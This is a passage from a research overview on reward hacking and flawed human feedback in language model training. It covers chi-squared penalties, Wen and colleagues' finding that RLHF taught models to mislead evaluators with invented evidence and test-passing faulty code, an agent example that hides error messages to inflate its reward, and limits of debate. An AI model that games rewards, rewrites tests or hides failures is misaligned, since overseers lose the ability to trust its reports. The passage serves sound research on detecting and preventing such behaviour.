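Suppose r = 0.6 and training raises the proxy by 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.33. If χ² is 4, it could fall by as much as 1. The method in *Correlated Proxies* therefore subtracts a chi-squared penalty from the proxy reward. The penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, 2026). For tasks with many steps, the divergence compares how often the two models reach each situation and take each action in it.

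Chi-squared divergence penalises rare outputs much more heavily than KL divergence does. The model that exploited a heavy tail at a KL divergence of about 0.02 has a chi-squared divergence of about a million. However, the chi-squared bound is conservative. In the best-of-n example with normal errors, it guarantees an improvement only up to n = 12, although the true value keeps rising well beyond that.

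A developer can estimate r by having people judge a sample of the starting model's outputs, which they are most likely to understand. The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of their judgements.

### Reward hacking in current models

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the cases reported in language models by what the model exploits. A model may exaggerate surface features that raters like, such as length, flattery or neat formatting. It may reach an answer by a shortcut and invent the reasoning, which a checker that reads only the final answer can't detect. Some models exploit the judge's blind spots, and some that use software tools rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass.

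The survey predicts that the problem will get worse as models become more capable. Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. But they tested only these two sizes and warned that more capable models might learn to manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not do.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, document a case from start to finish. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes/no legal questions, with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length but none for being right. A KL penalty was in place throughout. The average proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 test questions, the model changed as follows:

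| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model had mostly stopped answering. The reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit, so responses grew until the limit cut off the answer line at the end. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. The higher accuracy on answered questions is based on only about 35 answers, and in a smaller test that accuracy fell.

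How bad the outcome looks depends on how one scores a missing answer. Sahoo and Shenk's measure of true reward gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. By that measure, the average drops only from 0.10 to 0.03, because the model had been little better than chance and missing answers are not penalised. A developer who tracked only this average would have missed most of the change.

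The proxy was also deliberately poor. Its correlation with the true reward stayed near zero during training, so it never met the standard for a reasonable proxy in *Correlated Proxies*. The experiment shows that a KL penalty does not make up for a bad reward, but it provides little evidence about how quickly a good proxy would fail.

### Comparing the remedies

Limits on KL divergence are the most common remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty worked like stopping early, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping near the peak gold score does help, if a developer can find it. The chi-squared penalty has a stronger guarantee, but it sometimes stops optimisation sooner than necessary.

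Another approach is to trust high scores less where the reward model is unreliable. *Embedded Agency* suggests that Bayesian reasoning can deal with regressional Goodhart. Suppose true values have a variance of 1, and one response scores 4 on an unfamiliar topic where errors have a variance of 9. The formula from the best-of-n example gives it an expected true value of 4/10 = 0.4. A response that scores 2 on a familiar topic, where errors have a variance of 0.25, has an expected true value of 2/1.25 = 1.6, so it is the better choice. Pessimistic methods also subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Aouad and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhu and colleagues that a model optimised against the usual reward estimate can fail where one optimised against a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided that the data cover the relevant responses.

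Developers rarely know the error variance, but they can estimate it roughly by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. They then use the ensemble's lowest score, or lower its average score where the models disagree. Studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues found that this reduces overoptimisation, but in the words of the second study's title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". As with labelling functions, combining models can't remove a mistake they all share, such as overrating long answers.

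Fresh feedback deals with the cause that Gao and colleagues consider most important, the drift away from the responses on which the proxy was trained. They calculate that dividing the same distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds

β · d · log k

to the true reward. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, four rounds would raise the gain at d ≈ 4.5 from 1.8 to 4.3. They did not test this prediction. It assumes that every new reward model is as good for the current responses as the first one was for the original ones, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

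More direct support comes from Ye and Benton's story-writing model, which did far better when its grader kept learning from new expert assessments. But these were full written assessments, so the improvement may not have come only from their being new. Each round also needs an expert who can still judge what the model has started to produce.

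## Errors that the signal itself cannot reveal

More expert feedback helps only with mistakes that the experts don't repeat. Suppose several graders score a 200-word and a 400-word answer to the same question, and all of them add a point for every 100 words. Apart from small individual differences, they give the short answer a 5 and the long one a 7. Unbiased graders would give the same scores to answers that deserved a 5 and a 7, so the bias can't be detected from the scores alone. Hiring more graders with the same bias averages out the individual differences, but the averages stay at 5 and 7.

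### One set of labels, many possible targets

The equation g = f + e shows why. Take any function h, such as a bonus for length. For each teacher j,

g_j = f + e_j = (f + h) + (e_j − h).

If teacher j gives labels g_j = f + e_j, where f is the target and e_j is the teacher's error, the same labels fit a target f + h with errors e_j − h equally well. The target is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind leave more than one possibility. Comparing teachers doesn't help, because g₁ − g₂ = e₁ − e₂ whatever h is, so their disagreements never reveal the error they share. Label models such as Dawid and Skene's avoid the problem by assuming that errors are independent given the truth, an assumption that graders with a common bias violate.

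Some of this uncertainty is harmless because a developer would make the same decisions whichever target was correct. Li and Cai construct an example where the decisions would be opposite.

### Two teachers in two worlds

Every example in this construction has three features, u, z and v. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The student can use u and z but not v. Two teachers label the examples as follows:

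g₁ = 2u + z + v

g₂ = −2u + z − v.

In world A the target is ½u + v, and in world B it is −½u − v. The examples and the teachers' labels are identical in both worlds, so a developer without trusted labels can't tell which world is real. A student trained on the first teacher's labels learns 2u + z, and one trained on the second's learns −2u + z. The table gives the students' risks, or mean squared errors against the target.

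| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of teacher 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of teacher 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

In world A, teacher 1's student is worse than its teacher and teacher 2's student is better than its teacher. In world B, the reverse is true. The best mixture takes five eighths of its labels from teacher 1 in world A and three eighths in world B. The right mixture gives the student a risk of 2, and the mixture for the other world gives it a risk of 3. Equal weights give a risk of 2.25 in both worlds, which is 0.25 more than the developer could achieve by knowing which world holds. Li and Cai prove that no procedure without trusted labels can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

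### How many trusted labels close the gap

A few trusted labels are enough to settle this case. For two trained students s and s′, the difference in risk is

mean(s²) − mean(s′²) − 2 · mean(f · (s − s′)).

The developer can compute the first two terms from the students' predictions alone. In the example both terms equal 5, and s − s′ is 4u, so the only unknown is the average of f · u, which is +½ in world A and −½ in world B. The developer can choose between the students without learning the whole target. If they obtain the true value for 25 random examples and average f · u over them, they get the right sign more than 99% of the time.

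With m teachers, the students' predictions can differ in at most m − 1 independent directions, and only the target's component along those directions affects the choice of weights. Li and Cai show that a developer who sets the weights with n trusted labels can keep the expected extra risk, compared with the best mixture, to at most

v · d / n.

Here d is the number of unresolved directions, and v (no longer the feature above) is an upper limit on the mean square of the trusted labels after subtracting whatever is already known about the target. With five teachers, d is at most 4, so if v = 1, 400 trusted labels keep the extra risk to 0.01. The formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the student. Whether a linear student has a thousand parameters or a billion, it yields five candidates, one per teacher, and the trusted labels are needed only to choose their weights. Li and Cai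 also prove that no method can improve on the d/n rate in the worst case, though the constant in that lower limit is much smaller.

Knowing how the teachers work can reduce d. If a teacher is a least-squares fit on known features, its labels reveal the part of the target that those features capture. A direction that the teachers leave entirely hidden adds 1 to d, while a partly hidden one adds the squared cosine of its angle with the hidden part of the target, which is 0.25 at 60 degrees. In simulations, the extra risk for a given number of trusted labels roughly doubled each time d doubled.

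Checking whether the student will beat its teacher is a separate problem. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many labels. The number of labels also depends on how much the questions overlap. In one simulation, when all the questions concerned the same unresolved direction, a developer needed 100 to 110 trusted labels for a 90% chance of answering every question correctly, whether there were 2 questions or 256. When the questions concerned independent directions, the developer needed 175 labels for 2 questions and 749 for 256.

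The student's complexity does matter for the alternative, which is to ignore the weak teachers and train on the trusted labels alone. In Li and Cai's Gaussian model, the weak teachers stop being useful at roughly

n = σ² · (D − d) / r

trusted labels, where σ² is the noise in those labels, D is the effective number of dimensions in which the student must learn the target, and r is the best mixture's remaining excess risk. With σ² = 1, D = 1,000, d = 4 and r = 0.1, that point comes at about 10,000 labels.

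Random sampling can still miss rare errors. If one kind of question makes up 0.1% of the data, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 randomly sampled trusted labels include none of it. The theory assumes squared loss and a linear student, and the experiments use only synthetic data, so their numbers are at best a rough guide for a fine-tuned language model.

### Combining trusted and cheap labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to estimating an average. It uses cheap labels for all the examples and a small random sample of trusted labels to measure how far off the cheap ones are:

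estimate = mean of g over all examples + mean of (f − g) over the trusted sample.

Suppose an automatic grader approves 70% of 100,000 answers. Experts check a random sample of 400 and find that the grader wrongly approved 52 and wrongly rejected 12. The correction is (12 − 52)/400, or −10 percentage points, so the estimated share of correct answers is 60%. The 95% margin of error is about 3.8 points. With the experts' labels alone, the margin would be 4.8 points, and reducing it to 3.8 would take about 640 expert labels.

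The estimate is right on average no matter how biased the grader is, and a more accurate grader makes it more precise. If the grader is poor enough, f − g varies more than f, and the experts' labels alone give a more precise estimate. Li and Cai use the same correction by subtracting what is already known about the target from each trusted label.

The correction applies only to the mix of answers used to calculate it. Suppose half the answers are short and half are long, and the grader approves 2 percentage points too many of the short ones and 18 too many of the long ones. The overall correction is 10 points. If a developer then trains a model against this grader until all its answers are long, the old correction leaves an error of 8 points. To remove that error, the experts would have to label a new sample correctly. If they also overrate long answers, the correction will miss part of the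 bias.

### What is true and what the evaluator believes

For many tasks, the most trustworthy labels available are the judgements of people who can be wrong. In a 2021 report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu called the resulting problem "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it has learned about the world when people can't check it directly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises the report's distinction between a "direct translator", a model that reports what it internally represents as true, and a "human simulator", a model that reports what a person would conclude from the evidence available to that person.

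Suppose a model answers questions about a vault, and evaluators judge its answers from camera footage. As long as the footage is genuine, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and earn the same reward. If a thief empties the vault and replaces the footage with an old recording, the direct translator reports that the vault is empty, while the human simulator reports that nothing has changed. Evaluators who trust the recording will mark the true answer as wrong. If the training data contain such cases, the human simulator fits them better, and adding more labels from the same evaluators increases its advantage. Removing every case that might have fooled the evaluators makes the two models earn the same reward again, so training produces whichever is easier for the network to learn.

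A model may well encode the truth internally. Harris and colleagues cite studies in which a model's internal activations could predict whether a statement was true even when its text was misleading. But training won't necessarily make the model use that information in its answers.

Evaluators who see only part of what happened create a similar incentive. Suppose an agent installs software and succeeds 60% of the time. The evaluator sees only a log and gives a reward equal to the estimated probability that the installation worked. If the log shows every failure, the average reward is 0.6. If the agent hides all error messages, every log looks clean. An evaluator who thinks a clean log means success 90% of the time then gives an average reward of 0.9, although the agent's success rate has not changed.

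In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues identified conditions under which training on such feedback provably leads a model to make its results look better than they are, to spend effort on making good behaviour visible, or both. They also found that modelling what the evaluator can see sometimes recovers the true reward, up to a constant, but that in other realistic cases several different rewards still fit the feedback.

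### Feedback that rewards convincing mistakes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) misleads real people, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several readers without a time limit had already determined the correct answers. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether the program was correct.

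For the passages, the researchers tried a general reward model, trained on people's choices between chatbot responses on ChatbotArena, and a task-specific one, trained on people's evaluations of answers with arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgements.

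The researchers then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer about the passages, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Each group judged the responses that models gave to 250 questions before and after the reinforcement learning, without knowing which model had written each response.

| | Passages, general reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programs |
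|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong responses approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +18.3 points |

After training, evaluators approved more of the responses, but the responses were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were less accurate than a coin toss. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. A developer who kept correcting for the over-approval measured before training would have overestimated the trained model's accuracy by up to 14 points.

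The models' responses had changed in ways that suited the evaluators' habits. For the passages, the trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and made consistent arguments with subtle errors. In programming, they wrote partly wrong programs that passed all the evaluators' own tests, and the code was harder to read. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did no better than chance on the models in this experiment.

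The time limits probably made the effect larger. Three minutes is far too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because the reward depended only on two easy tests. The passage results with the general reward model are better evidence, because that reward came from ordinary human preferences and nobody had designed it with a particular flaw.

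### Whether more capable students make this better or worse

A more capable student may rely less on its labels because it represents the truth more accurately. As Harris and colleagues explain the argument, neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. If a pre-trained model already represents what is true, honest answers may be the simplest pattern that fits mostly accurate feedback, while fitting the evaluators' mistakes would require learning a list of exceptions. The larger students in Burns and colleagues' experiments did copy fewer of their teachers' mistakes. But Harris and colleagues point out that some mistakes are also simple. "Agree with the user" is a short rule, and evaluators who like agreement reward it heavily.

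A more capable student can also predict its evaluators better, which makes it easier to tell them what they want to hear. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) argue in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A shared blind spot would have this effect, because developers can penalise only cheating that someone detects, and a model can avoid the penalty by behaving honestly or by hiding its cheating better.

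No one has directly tested either view with human errors. Wen and colleagues trained only models with about 7 billion parameters, so their results don't show how the effect changes with size. Burns and colleagues used small models as teachers, whose mistakes may be harder for a student to imitate than a person's. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Jan Leike, who worked on the weak-to-strong experiments, describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones.

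One proposal uses the students' abilities to help the evaluator. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges the argument. The theory represents this as a tree that breaks a hard question into smaller ones, with human judgements at the ends of the branches. Debate could help a judge who has overlooked something, since the opposing system has an incentive to point it out. But if people consistently get some of the small questions wrong, a system could win by steering the argument towards those questions. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving acknowledge this weakness and propose changes that would partly reduce it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), lists good human input among the conditions that debate needs to produce a sound training signal.

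Irving discussed this approach with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, at a conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) opens with their wider disagreement. Yudkowsky expects that current human institutions cannot align systems far more capable than people, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Their views on this approach look closer given Irving's own work on human error, which treats debate as dependent on the quality of human judgement and unable to replace it.

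### Telling the student how reliable the signal is

Developers who know something about their evaluators' weaknesses can include that knowledge in the training data, a method Harris and colleagues call evaluation-conditioned training. Each training example describes the evaluator behind its feedback, for example by stating how easily a user's claims sway that evaluator. When the model is in use, the developers instead describe an ideal evaluator that never appeared in training.

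In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If the answer was right, the model received at least 1 for agreeing and nothing for disagreeing. If the values of s are evenly spread, a model that doesn't know s loses nothing on average by always agreeing. A model that knows s can learn to contradict wrong answers when s is below 1. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator was not suggestible at all (s = 0).

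Models trained with descriptions accepted wrong answers at a rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without them. Accuracy was 73.8% with descriptions and 51.5% without. Randomly assigned descriptions brought no benefit, so the improvement came from the content of the descriptions, not the extra text.

A second experiment used political articles, all slanted, with labels from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. When asked for unbiased text, a model trained with the labels was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without them. However, the original model had scored 82.0% before training on any slanted articles, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. The judge and the writer of the training articles were language models from the same family, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as only indicative.

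The method relies on knowledge from outside the feedback. In the addition task, the researchers knew exactly how suggestible each evaluator was. Honesty also earned the higher reward whenever the user's answer was right, and in about half the cases where it was wrong. Graders who all favour long answers without realising it could not describe that bias. Even with accurate descriptions, the method was unreliable. The model learned to follow the descriptions in six of nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and kept agreeing with wrong answers in the other three. The researchers could tell which runs had failed because they knew the correct sums.
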